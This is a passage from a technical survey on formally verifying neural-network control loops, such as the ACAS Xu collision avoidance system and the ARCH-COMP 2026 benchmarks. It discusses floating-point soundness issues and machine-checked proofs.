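700/0.05236 ≈ 13,369 feet

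After s seconds of turning, the drone has moved sideways by 13,369·(1 − cos(0.05236·s)) feet. The two aircraft draw level after about 5.19 seconds of turning, when the drone is 490 feet to the side. That is inside the 500-foot limit, so it counts as a collision in the model. A weaker or later turn moves the drone less far sideways and lets the two aircraft draw level sooner.

Therefore, no network could make safe either this start or any start close enough to it. The safety claim for the whole starting set is false, so no refinement of the analysis could have raised the result to 100%.

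But such starts make up far less than 1% of the set. If the intruder's heading is off by 0.01 radians, it drifts about 37 feet to one side before the aircraft meet, and an immediate strong turn to the other side then keeps them about 520 feet apart. So nearly all of the undecided 9.7% must have another explanation.

A short detection range and a delayed command together cause this collision. If commands took effect immediately, the same strong turn would leave almost 700 feet between the aircraft.

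### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for real collisions over a much wider range of encounters. The drone flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200, and each can have any heading. The aircraft may also start at different altitudes, so the analysis involves all 45 networks. They always start more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range for which the designers trained the networks. As in the 2020 model, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect and the drone follows every advisory exactly.

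Their method adds a step to the controller that rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before they reach the network. Only finitely many inputs are then possible, so the program can run the network on each one instead of bounding its outputs. This works for a network of any size or type.

Trying every grid point would still take too long, so the analysis starts from the collisions:

1. It divides all possible collision states into cells.
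2. For each cell, it computes the set of states one second earlier. This step is exact for the model, because with a fixed turn rate the motion is linear if the variables are the positions and the components of the velocities.
3. It runs the networks on every rounded state that overlaps this set and keeps only those states where the resulting advisory leads into the cell.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the states that are left. If none are left, no encounter can end in that collision cell. If one of them lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, the rounded system has a path from an allowed start to a collision.

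Bak and Tran then simulate the system again from that start, using the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft do not collide, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this refinement ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one.

The first attempt covered the full range of speeds, with 1,267,200 collision cells. Finding a starting state from which the original system also collides usually took less than a minute.

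In one of these encounters, the drone flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a right turn at the first reading within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. After 56 more seconds, the aircraft are 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that networks with a longer range could prevent this collision by advising the turn earlier.

In a second, more troubling encounter, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches from behind while the drone, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the intruder's path. Given their starting positions and speeds, the two aircraft would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if neither turned. The network instead advises a right turn, which brings the drone back into the intruder's path, and 54 seconds later they are 254 feet apart.

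In another collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right when the angle θ jumps from −π to π, directly behind the drone. Bak and Tran consider the jump in θ the likely cause.

Random simulation would rarely have found such cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, about one in 88,000 ended in a collision, typically with a slow drone and a fast intruder. The fastest drone in any of these collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 882 feet per second.

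### A proof for fast drones

Since a slow drone often cannot escape, Bak and Tran next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the collision cells number

16 positions × 4 drone speeds × 24 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 advisories × 2 altitude cases = 3,686,400

The analysis took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and proved that all 3.7 million of these cases are unreachable. The rounded system is therefore safe at these speeds. The proof does not extend to the original controller, whose networks receive unrounded inputs and may return a different advisory between two grid points. An operator who wanted to rely on the proof would have to build the rounding into the drone.

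The limit of 1,000 feet per second is fairly sharp. Between 950 and 1,000, the search found a real collision in the original system, with the drone at 964 feet per second and the aircraft initially at different altitudes. The collision is narrow, at a distance of 498.5 feet.

### Why the two results do not conflict

A system with known collisions and a proof covering 90.3% of its starts may seem contradictory, but the two analyses concern different encounters:

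| | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's speed | 700 ft/s | 100–1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 600 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s |
| Distance at the start | 8,000 ft | More than 60,760 ft |
| Command takes effect | One second after the reading | At once |
| Controller in the proof | Original networks | Networks with rounded inputs |
| Instants covered | All | One per second |

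The collisions that Bak and Tran describe all happen at speeds other than 700 and 600 feet per second, so none of them begins in a cell that the 2020 proof declared safe, and none shows that an undecided cell is unsafe. The proof for fast drones does not settle the undecided cells either, because it starts at 1,000 feet per second and concerns the rounded system.

A backward search for the 2020 model looks computationally feasible. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, they needed only 38,400 collision cells and 60.6 seconds. An analyst would have to set the speeds to 700 and 600, add the one-second delay and start the encounters on the 8,000-foot circle. The search should find the unavoidable head-on collision, and any other collisions it found would show which undecided cells are unsafe. To prove the remaining cells safe for the original networks, the analyst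 would still need tighter versions of the 2020 enclosures.

### Proofs for selected encounters

Other groups have applied tighter set representations to the same five networks, but for fewer initial conditions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define ten encounters at equal altitude, including a head-on approach and several from the side. Each encounter fixes the speeds and headings and lets the drone's initial position vary by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other. Two tools based on star sets, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten safe. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum took 172 seconds, partly because nnenum splits sets only when necessary and partly because it uses an approximate linear model of the plant.

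Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contrast this complete success with the 75% that the 2020 analysis achieved for intruders from the side. Star sets are tighter than boxes, but the tasks differ too much for the contrast to show how much that helps. In their encounters, the aircraft start more than 38,000 feet apart, compared with 8,000 in the 2020 model, so the drone has far more room to react. Commands also take effect at once. The cells that the 2020 analysis could not decide are still open.

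In two of the ten encounters, the two tools computed different advisories at one step, and the paths separated from there. When the researchers simulated one of these encounters 1,000 times with each tool's model, the drone's sideways position differed by 243 feet on average and by up to about 1,100 feet. They suspect that the cause is different solvers or small differences in how the tools implement the aircraft's motion. Both tools still verified every encounter as safe, but when two advisories have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen and therefore which path the proof covers.

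In a 2022 comparison of tools, Clavière and colleagues used 225 smaller problems, taken from ACAS Xu, from a vertical collision avoidance system and from a pole balanced on a cart. Each problem consisted of one initial state, an uncertainty around it and a time horizon. At least one tool solved 97.3% of them. Proofs for small sets of initial states are therefore feasible, but it is difficult to cover the whole range of encounters with such sets.

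*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, combines nnenum with Verse. It uses Verse to estimate from simulated runs how fast neighbouring trajectories spread apart. The resulting bounds hold only with high probability, so the guarantee is weaker than that of validated simulation.

### Horizontal CAS, a simplified version

An earlier closed-loop proof covered Horizontal CAS (HCAS), a simpler relative of ACAS Xu. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer divided the entire HCAS state space into cells and used bounds on the networks to work out which cells the aircraft could reach. Their method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and a delay before the pilot responds, all of which the other proofs leave out.

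According to Bak and Tran, the analysis took 227 processor hours and 74 million cells, although its networks have only half as many neurons per layer and both speeds are fixed, at 200 and 185 feet per second. At those speeds, Bak and Tran needed one minute for the larger networks. Much of that difference comes from rounding, which lets them run a network instead of taking the difficult step of bounding it.

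### Where the matter stands

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into a series of eight benchmarks. The easiest varies only the initial distance. The hardest varies the distance, both speeds and the intruder's heading, and they judged that the tools of the time could not fully verify it. Of a million simulated encounters of the hardest kind, about eight ended in a collision. When the intruder turned at a constant rate instead of flying straight, about 400 to 600 did.

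The original networks are not safe across that whole range of speeds, since Bak and Tran found collisions within it. A better tool can therefore only map which combinations of speed, distance and heading are safe, as Clavière and colleagues did for one pair of speeds.

In another recent approach, Christensen and colleagues study "safety nets" for HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS. They compare the network with the lookup table at every grid point and store the correct entry wherever the two disagree. In the aircraft, the controller checks the stored entries first and runs the network only if none applies. The networks in their best designs reproduce at least 97% of the table, so few entries need to be stored. The complete system for HCAS is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

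An earlier version for ACAS Xu compared the network with the table over whole boxes. It used DeepPoly's linear bounds first, then exact solvers for the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. The 2026 version checks only the grid points, and an aircraft is almost never exactly on one.

A safety net removes the errors that the network introduced, but the drone is then only as safe as the table, which could give poor advice in some encounters. The head-on collision in the 2020 model would happen with any controller. A proof that the aircraft stay apart must still account for their motion, whether a network or a table chooses the turns.

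## What current tools prove and at what cost

The ACAS Xu analysis took 12 days because it had to cover a large starting set. For smaller starting sets, current tools often finish within seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results of the yearly ARCH competition, the broadest comparison of these tools. The developers of four tools tried them on 12 benchmarks, which make 23 problems because several have more than one controller or starting condition. All tools ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory.

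| Tool | Plant | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Polynomial zonotopes |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models, computed by Flow* | Linear bounds from CROWN and its successor |
| immrax | Intervals, or polytopes around a central trajectory | Linear bounds from CROWN |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | Zonotopes |

According to its developers, CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds symbolically with the Taylor models. This contradicts Shen and Chou's statement that only intervals pass between the two parts.

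### Verdicts and times

At least one tool reached a verdict on 21 of the 23 problems. The tools proved 14 of these and found violations in the other seven. The table gives a selection, with a dash where a tool has no result:

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
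| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s | – | proved, 66 s |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 4 | proved, 4.7 s | proved, 7.1 s | proved, 0.04 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | – | proved, 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unknown, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | – | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | – | unknown, 9.5 s |
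| Airplane | 12 | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | – | violated, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown, 95 s | – | – | unknown, 7.5 s |
| CartPole | 4 | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | – | – |

No tool is fastest on every problem. Even on a single plant, TORA, JuliaReach is far faster than CORA and CROWN-Reach with the sigmoid controller and far slower with the ReLU controller. The sigmoid problem doesn't require splitting the starting set, but for the ReLU controller JuliaReach splits it into 240 cells and analyses them one after another, while CROWN-Reach needs only 12.

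Running time depends on more than the number of cells. On the double pendulum, JuliaReach took 12 times as long as CROWN-Reach, even though it used only 72 cells and CROWN-Reach used 225. CROWN-Reach processes many cells in parallel.

CORA returned "unknown" on the double pendulum in less than six seconds. It might have succeeded if it had split the starting set, as it did for one of the navigation controllers. The time reported with an "unknown" verdict is therefore only how long the tool ran before it stopped, and doesn't measure how hard the problem is.

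The quadrotor has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. CORA proves this about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which needs 1,024 cells. The slower proof is useful as a check on CORA's, because Wang and colleagues had found an earlier version of CORA unsound on a quadrotor task. The quadrotor is also the only plant with 12 state variables that has a proof in the competition, since the airplane violates its requirement.

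Immrax has results for only six problems, and they apply to a loop in which the network acts continuously. The result for one of them, attitude control of a rigid body, is unclear because the results table marks it as violated but the text describes it as verified.

### Vertical collision avoidance

One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that tells pilots to climb or descend. It has nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. At each of the next ten one-second steps, the two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically.

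An advisory often leaves the pilot a choice of three accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. The tools simplify this by always taking either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder:

| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
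| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases and took less than 0.4 seconds for each. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration and reached the same verdicts.

A hand calculation shows that the networks are not to blame for the last two rows. The strongest upward acceleration that any advisory allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². An aircraft descending at 25.5 ft/s therefore loses at least

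2 · 25.5 − ½ · 10.7 · 2² ≈ 29.5 feet

in the first two seconds. If it starts 129 feet above the intruder, it is then only 99.5 feet above it. At 28.5 ft/s the loss is at least 35.5 feet, which is too much even from 133 feet. No network could meet the requirement at these two rates.

At 22.5 ft/s, the outcome depends on how strongly the pilot accelerates. If the network immediately tells the pilot to stop descending, the vertical distance never falls below about 102 feet with the middle acceleration, but it falls to about 98 feet with the weakest.

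These violations are not near-collisions, since the aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and at least 15 seconds remain at every step the requirement covers. The proofs also cover less than the full requirement, because they always take the worst acceleration instead of checking every sequence of choices. A different acceleration changes the state the network reads next and might lead to a different advisory.

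The plant is a formula that advances the state in one-second steps, so the benchmark needs no validated simulation. It also tests very little branching between commands. CROWN-Reach checks that only one advisory is possible at each step, and the CORA and JuliaReach teams wrote special programs because their tools do not support several networks in discrete time. An analyst whose controller chooses from a list of commands should therefore not assume that these tools can follow several possible commands at once, which the analysis of ACAS Xu required.

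### Two problems without a complete proof

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and must slow down as it gets closer. Its position (x, y) and velocity (vₓ, v_y) must satisfy

√(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · √(x² + y²)

for 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this nonlinear condition, the only one of its kind in the competition. With a linear condition, a tool only has to find the largest value of a weighted sum over the enclosure. Here it has to compare two square roots, and it loses precision if it bounds them separately.

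The margin is also thin. At the nearest starting position, the check fails if the enclosure is only about 2% wider than the starting range of velocities.

Neither point fully explains CORA's result, because its reachable set grows out of control while the simulated runs remain stable. The way a tool checks the condition cannot cause that growth. Because the plant's equations are linear, the growth probably comes from the bounds on the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons, and from the way those bounds combine with the plant analysis.

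The docking task is easier with a different kind of controller, built from Boolean lookup tables. Kresse and colleagues trained three of their cell-based controllers for it. Wherever the proof failed, they searched for other commands that would avoid the violation, going back to earlier decisions if changing the last one was too late. They proved all three repaired controllers safe until docking, though the competition's own network still has no proof. In the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation, they changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

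In the CartPole benchmark, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It issues a command every 0.02 seconds, and the requirement extends to 10 seconds, so the analysis must cover 500 decisions. No other benchmark has more than 50. Each decision can add over-approximation. If the enclosure grew by 1% per decision relative to the true set, it would be 1.6 times as wide as the true set after 50 decisions and 145 times as wide after 500.

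The target is also small. The cart's position and the pole's angle can each start up to 0.1 from zero, but from the eighth second on they must stay within 0.001 of zero. The enclosure must therefore shrink a hundredfold despite the error that each decision adds.

CORA succeeds when its developers reduce the range of every starting variable to 40% of its original width. This smaller set contains 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the original volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of that size, three along each variable. At 227 seconds each, the 81 proofs would take about five hours, but boxes away from the centre may be harder to prove.

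### Little change in verdicts since 2025

The 2026 competition reused the benchmarks and hardware from 2025, which *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes. The four tools that returned reached almost exactly the same verdicts as in 2025. A fifth tool, NNV, did not return. From 2024 to 2025, the returning tools had gained just one proof, by CORA.

The main change in 2026 was in JuliaReach's speed:

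| Problem | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s |

JuliaReach's developers had rewritten the libraries for Taylor models, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower. Some of the speedup may therefore only restore earlier performance. JuliaReach became slower on a few problems, such as the navigation task with the controller trained on sets, where its time rose from 5.2 to 7.6 seconds.

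Small differences in running time mean little. Manzanas Lopez and the other organisers reported that immrax took 0.066 seconds for adaptive cruise control in 2025. It took 0.12 seconds in 2026, although no reported change explains the increase.

### Choosing a tool

The organisers deliberately do not rank the tools. They chose the benchmarks by compromise and acknowledge that the selection may favour some tools. A tool's programming language also affects its running time. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use graphics processors, but the published description of the server does not list one, so both may run faster on other hardware.

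The times also exclude the time spent finding good settings. Each team tunes its own tool for each benchmark. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranges from 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums to 0.5 for spacecraft docking, and its developers also choose how to divide the starting set. A new user has to find such settings by trial and error, which can take much longer than the final run.

An analyst can narrow the choice in several ways:

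- **Timing.** The tool must analyse the loop as it will run. This rules out immrax, in its current form, for a controller that holds each command for a full period.
- **Commands.** If the controller chooses from a list, the tool must be able to follow every command that the bounds leave possible.
- **Starting set.** CORA is a good first choice for a wide set with many uncertain variables, given its quadrotor result. For a narrow set, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach are all worth trying.
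- **Plant model.** For a plant that really is defined in discrete time, alpha-beta-CROWN is another option, as Li and colleagues show.

When one tool returns "unknown", a second is worth trying. CORA proved the quadrotor but not the double pendulum, while JuliaReach did the reverse. Changing tools may not help if the difficulty lies in the Taylor expansion of the plant. Xie and Alanwar point out that every tool in ARCH's separate category for nonlinear systems has used Taylor expansions for the past five years.

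The competition's code is public, so an analyst can start from the settings for a similar benchmark. However, complete control loops have no standard file format. The organisers supply most networks in the common ONNX format but share plant models as program code and requirements as plain text. The analyst has to enter the plant, the control period and the requirement separately for each tool, and a mistake there can produce a valid proof about the wrong system.

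### Larger systems and real hardware

The competition's controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs that act directly on the plant. Verifiers can handle far larger networks on their own, such as DeepZ's image network with 88,500 hidden neurons. A control loop is harder to verify because the analysis passes through the network at every decision, and each pass starts from a set that already contains surplus states.

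Shen and Chou recently tested DiffReach on plants with many more variables, including the group of six quadrotors with 72 state variables and a planar robot arm with ten joints and 40. Over 100 steps of 0.01 seconds, the bounds on the position of the arm's tip were 1.8 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 2.0 times in the other. Dividing the starting set into 512 cells reduced these factors to 1.5 and 1.4 and took 0.39 seconds on a graphics processor. They describe no neural controller for the quadrotor group or the arm, so these results mainly show how well the plant analysis scales.

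They also used reachable sets on a real robot, a Kuka arm that pushes a T-shaped object to a goal. While the arm moves, a planner compares many sequences of actions. It bounds the reachable set for each sequence and penalizes sequences whose set is large or enters a forbidden area. The planner runs about ten times per second, or five with an extra step that refines the best plan.

This experiment shows that the calculation is fast enough to run during operation, but it does not prove the robot safe. The bounds apply to a neural network that predicts how the object moves, and the real object may move differently. A bad score also makes the planner less likely to choose an unsafe plan but does not rule that plan out.

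The type of controller can affect the time needed to verify and repair it as much as its size does. Kresse and colleagues studied a simpler cruise-control task in which the lead car drives at constant speed, and gave each method the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. Verifying and repairing a lookup-table controller took about 2 seconds. For ReLU networks, a different verifier combined with retraining took 1,760 seconds on average. Because the methods also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of controller type. These experiments involve few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more of them the most important remaining challenge.

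## Checking what a finished proof covers

A verdict of "proved" applies to the system the analyst entered into the tool. That system can differ from the real one in its timing, arithmetic, horizon and physics. The verdict doesn't show these differences, so anyone deciding whether to accept the proof has to check for them separately.

### Motion between readings

Some proofs cover the state only at separate instants. Bak and Tran, for example, check for collisions once a second. In their proof for fast drones, the two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second. At that speed the intruder crosses the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle in 0.42 seconds, so it can enter and leave the circle between two checks.

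They note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the starting set, which in a backward search is the set of collisions. A crude way to do this is to increase the radius of the collision circle from 500 to 1,700 feet. Every instant is within half a second of a check, and the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 1,200 feet in that time, so aircraft that are at least 1,700 feet apart at every check never come within 500 feet of each other. But the larger circle has almost 12 times the area, so the search takes longer and may report encounters that are harmless.

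A proof may also fail to cover the real plant if the tool replaces the plant's differential equation with a step formula. For example, suppose the plant is x' = x, starting at 1, and states above 2.65 are unsafe. Ten Euler steps of 0.1 seconds end at 2.594, so the discretised plant is safe for one second, but the real plant reaches 2.718. With the same steps, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta formula misses the true value by only 0.000002, but a proof must still include that error.

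Xie and Alanwar certify this fourth-order formula, not the plant. To cover the plant, they would also need to enclose, at each step, the difference between the formula and the true solution, and the motion within the step. They argue that the difference is far smaller than the other errors because it shrinks with the fifth power of the step size. This is a good reason to expect the same result for the plant, but a proof requires computing the enclosures.

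### When commands take effect

Whether the competition's single pendulum meets its safety requirement depends on the timing of the loop. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175, and from 0.5 to 1 second its angle must lie between 0 and 1. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that holds each command for 0.05 seconds. Immrax lets the network act continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues report a violation for that loop. In a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set, the angle is still above 1 after half a second. The requirement also fails in the Euler version of the pendulum. These results are compatible because they concern three different loops.

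In the example loop, the state gets closer to zero in half a second with a held command than with continuous feedback, because the held command still pushes as hard as it did at the start. Something similar may explain why holding a command helps in the pendulum.

The control period in a real computer also varies a little. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, count timing uncertainty among the practical limits of the components in autonomous systems. If the period can be anything from 0.045 to 0.055 seconds, the analyst can pass on an enclosure of all states between those two times instead of the box at exactly 0.05 seconds. The analysis then needs enough periods to cover the horizon even if every period lasts only 0.045 seconds.

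Some benchmark descriptions are ambiguous about timing. For CartPole, Sasaki and colleagues give a "latency" of 0.02 seconds, whereas most of the other benchmarks have a sampling time. This could mean the control period or a delay before each command takes effect, and a proof that assumes one does not cover the other.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers store most numbers only approximately. Double precision, the usual format in scientific software, keeps about 16 significant digits, and the processor normally rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store. Near 10²⁰, these numbers are 16,384 apart. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. The computer returns 0 instead of 2020 because 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds back to 10²⁰.

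A verifier that computes an upper bound in this way could certify that a quantity never exceeds 0 when it is 2020. Interval libraries avoid this with outward rounding, which rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. For the sum above, they return [0, 16,384], which is wide but contains the true value.

Many network verifiers don't round outwards. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this produces false certificates. They darkened an image until MIPVerify, an exact verifier, could only just certify the image classifier as robust on it. Then they made tiny random changes to a nearby image until the network, running on real hardware, misclassified it. They found such images for several CPU and GPU implementations of the same network. They also produced false results from CROWN by choosing the network's weights themselves.

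Zombori and colleagues built a network in which one neuron adds ω, −ω and 1, with ω larger than 2⁵³. The sum is 1 if the 1 is added last, but 0 if the 1 is added to ω first, because rounding removes it. The deployed network computed 1 for some inputs, and the solvers behind MIPVerify missed this. The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of parameters with three solvers, and all three gave the wrong answer every time. Such large weights are easy to notice, so the researchers also tried spreading ω over 20 or 50 layers, and the attack still almost always worked.

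These attacks need an input at the edge of what the verifier accepts, or a network that someone designed to make it give a wrong result. An analyst who receives a network from an untrusted supplier has to worry about both. For a network from the analyst's own team, the bounds will usually be loose by much more than any rounding error.

According to Zombori and colleagues, the published version of ReluVal computes the coefficients of its symbolic intervals in ordinary floating point, so it is not completely reliable. The network bounds in the 2020 analysis of ACAS Xu discussed earlier came from ReluVal, so they are sound only up to rounding. Zombori and colleagues add that the developers of nnenum deliberately accepted unreliable arithmetic for speed. Neither fact makes a particular verdict likely to be wrong, but a reviewer should ask for a rerun with outward rounding before relying on it.

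### Rounding in the deployed network

Even if a verifier's arithmetic is exact, its proof covers an ideal network that adds without rounding. The deployed network does round, so its results depend on the order of the additions.

Rounding can break properties that a verifier relies on. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases, so a verifier can bound it on an interval by evaluating it at both ends. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version does decrease in places. It returns 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at about 15.000003, so evaluating the ends of that interval gives an upper bound smaller than the lower bound.

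In principle, an analyst could avoid the mismatch by verifying the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they did reach was wrong. The common ONNX file format doesn't resolve the mismatch either, because it omits many details that determine rounding.

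For now, it is more practical to bound the rounding error and add that bound to the network's output. A standard result in numerical analysis is that the error in a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about n·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of the additions. For 50 products, this factor is about 0.000003. An analyst can carry these errors through the layers to get a bound δ on the total error in each output. If the controller's command is continuous, the analysis then widens the command's interval by δ on both sides.

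A controller that picks the command with the lowest score needs more care, because a tiny error in a score can change the command completely. If each score can be off by δ, the analysis has to keep every command i whose score has a lower bound lᵢ of at most the smallest upper bound plus 2δ, since the controller may pick any of them. This can add branches, but only where two scores are nearly equal.

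The bound for sums covers different orders of addition, but not every fast algorithm. Jia and Rinard found larger errors in the Winograd method, which some graphics libraries use for convolutions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) attributes apparent randomness on identical graphics processors to mismatched orders of addition. Its experiments found only one source of true randomness, in a few routines that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. A team can therefore fix the hardware, the software version and the order of addition, and get the same command for the same input every time.

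Small embedded computers often use fixed-point numbers, where rounding errors are much larger. With eight binary digits after the point, a single rounding can change a value by 0.002. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* notes that current reachability analyses assume real numbers and don't account for rounding. If engineers convert a network to fixed point after the proof, the analyst must either bound the change in its outputs or analyse the converted network.

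### Machine-checked components

A sound algorithm doesn't guarantee a correct program, as CORA's earlier error on a quadrotor task showed. One remedy is to write the program in a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

Several parts of a closed-loop analysis now exist in this form. In 2018 Fabian Immler published a validated integrator that he proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proof covers both the integration formula and the arithmetic. Immler used the integrator to check the computations behind a theorem about the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system.

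For networks, *TorchLean* (2026) provides interval bounds and CROWN-style linear bounds in the proof assistant Lean. The bounds are computed from the same description of the network that is used to run it, so no conversion can introduce a mismatch. A checker can also recompute the bounds in a certificate step by step and reject the certificate if they don't match. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program for ReLU networks, verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program computes Lipschitz bounds once, then uses them to check whether small input changes could alter a given classification. This is a narrower task than bounding every command over a box.

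Joining the verified parts takes code that neither proof covers. That code decides which box to pass to the network and when each command takes effect. It also converts angles, applies the normalisation constants and merges boxes. If it passes the end box where the timing model requires the starting box, the result is wrong even though both components work correctly.

A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking for all the sets that the analysis computed, not just the verdict, and checking them with a small independent program. For every integration step, the program tests whether the rough box B satisfies its inclusion and recomputes the end box. For every reading, it bounds the network again and tests whether the next list contains every resulting pair of state and command. Checking the sets is simpler than finding them because the program doesn't need to choose step sizes or decide where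 to split. It must take the plant's equations and the unsafe set from the original specification, or it will repeat any mistake in the tool's input.

### After the horizon

The competition's cruise-control proof covers five seconds and does not rule out a collision after that. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that a guarantee for a few seconds is often not enough, because cruise control has to be safe for the whole trip.

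An analysis over a bounded time can prove safety for all time if it finds a set of states that contains every allowed starting state. From every state in this set, the loop must return to the set within one period without passing through an unsafe state. In the example loop, the set is [−1, 1], and the analysis uses the zonotope bound on the network to show that all states in it return to [−0.75, 0.75].

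If the starting set doesn't map into itself, a larger set may. The analyst can run the analysis for some time, take the set where the enclosure settles, enlarge it a little and test whether the result maps into itself. Any guess is allowed, as with the rough boxes in validated simulation, because only the test has to be rigorous.

Some models have no bounded set of states that the system never leaves. The cruise-control benchmark describes each car by its absolute position, and two cars that keep moving forward will eventually leave any bounded set of positions. The analyst can use the gap between the cars instead, because neither the network nor the requirement depends on the absolute positions. But the model also has the lead car brake forever, so it stops after about 16 seconds and then drives backwards. The analyst must change the equations before a proof over a longer time is meaningful.

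### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Teuber and colleagues get unlimited guarantees without computing reachable sets. They use differential dynamic logic (dL), which describes systems that combine program steps with differential equations. In dL, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. A safety claim has the form

start → [(controller; plant)*] safe

where the star stands for any number of repetitions.

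The method separates the physics from the network. First, a person proves safety for a control envelope, a rule that gives the acceptable commands in each state. For the example loop, the envelope could allow any command u with |x + 0.5u| ≤ 1. The state moves in a straight line from x to x + 0.5u during a period, so if it starts in [−1, 1], it stays there for that period and every later one.

The second step is to show that the network's output always stays within the envelope, meaning that |x + 0.5·N(x)| ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. This check involves a single pass through the network and no differential equation. A zonotope keeps the link between state and command, so it bounds the expression by 0.75 and proves the property. Separate intervals for state and command lose that link and give a bound of 1.5, which is too loose to prove it.

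For real plants, the second question usually contains products and several alternative conditions, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues split the question into many linear ones for existing verifiers and treat the remaining cases exactly. They applied the method to cruise control, vertical collision avoidance and steering. For vertical collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and, for others, listed the regions where the network breaks the rule.

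The drawback is that somebody has to find the envelope and prove it safe. The literature already contains suitable envelopes for aircraft and cars, but finding one for a new plant with twelve state variables may be harder than running a reachability tool. The network must also satisfy the envelope throughout a region that may include states the loop never reaches, so this check can fail even when the loop is safe.

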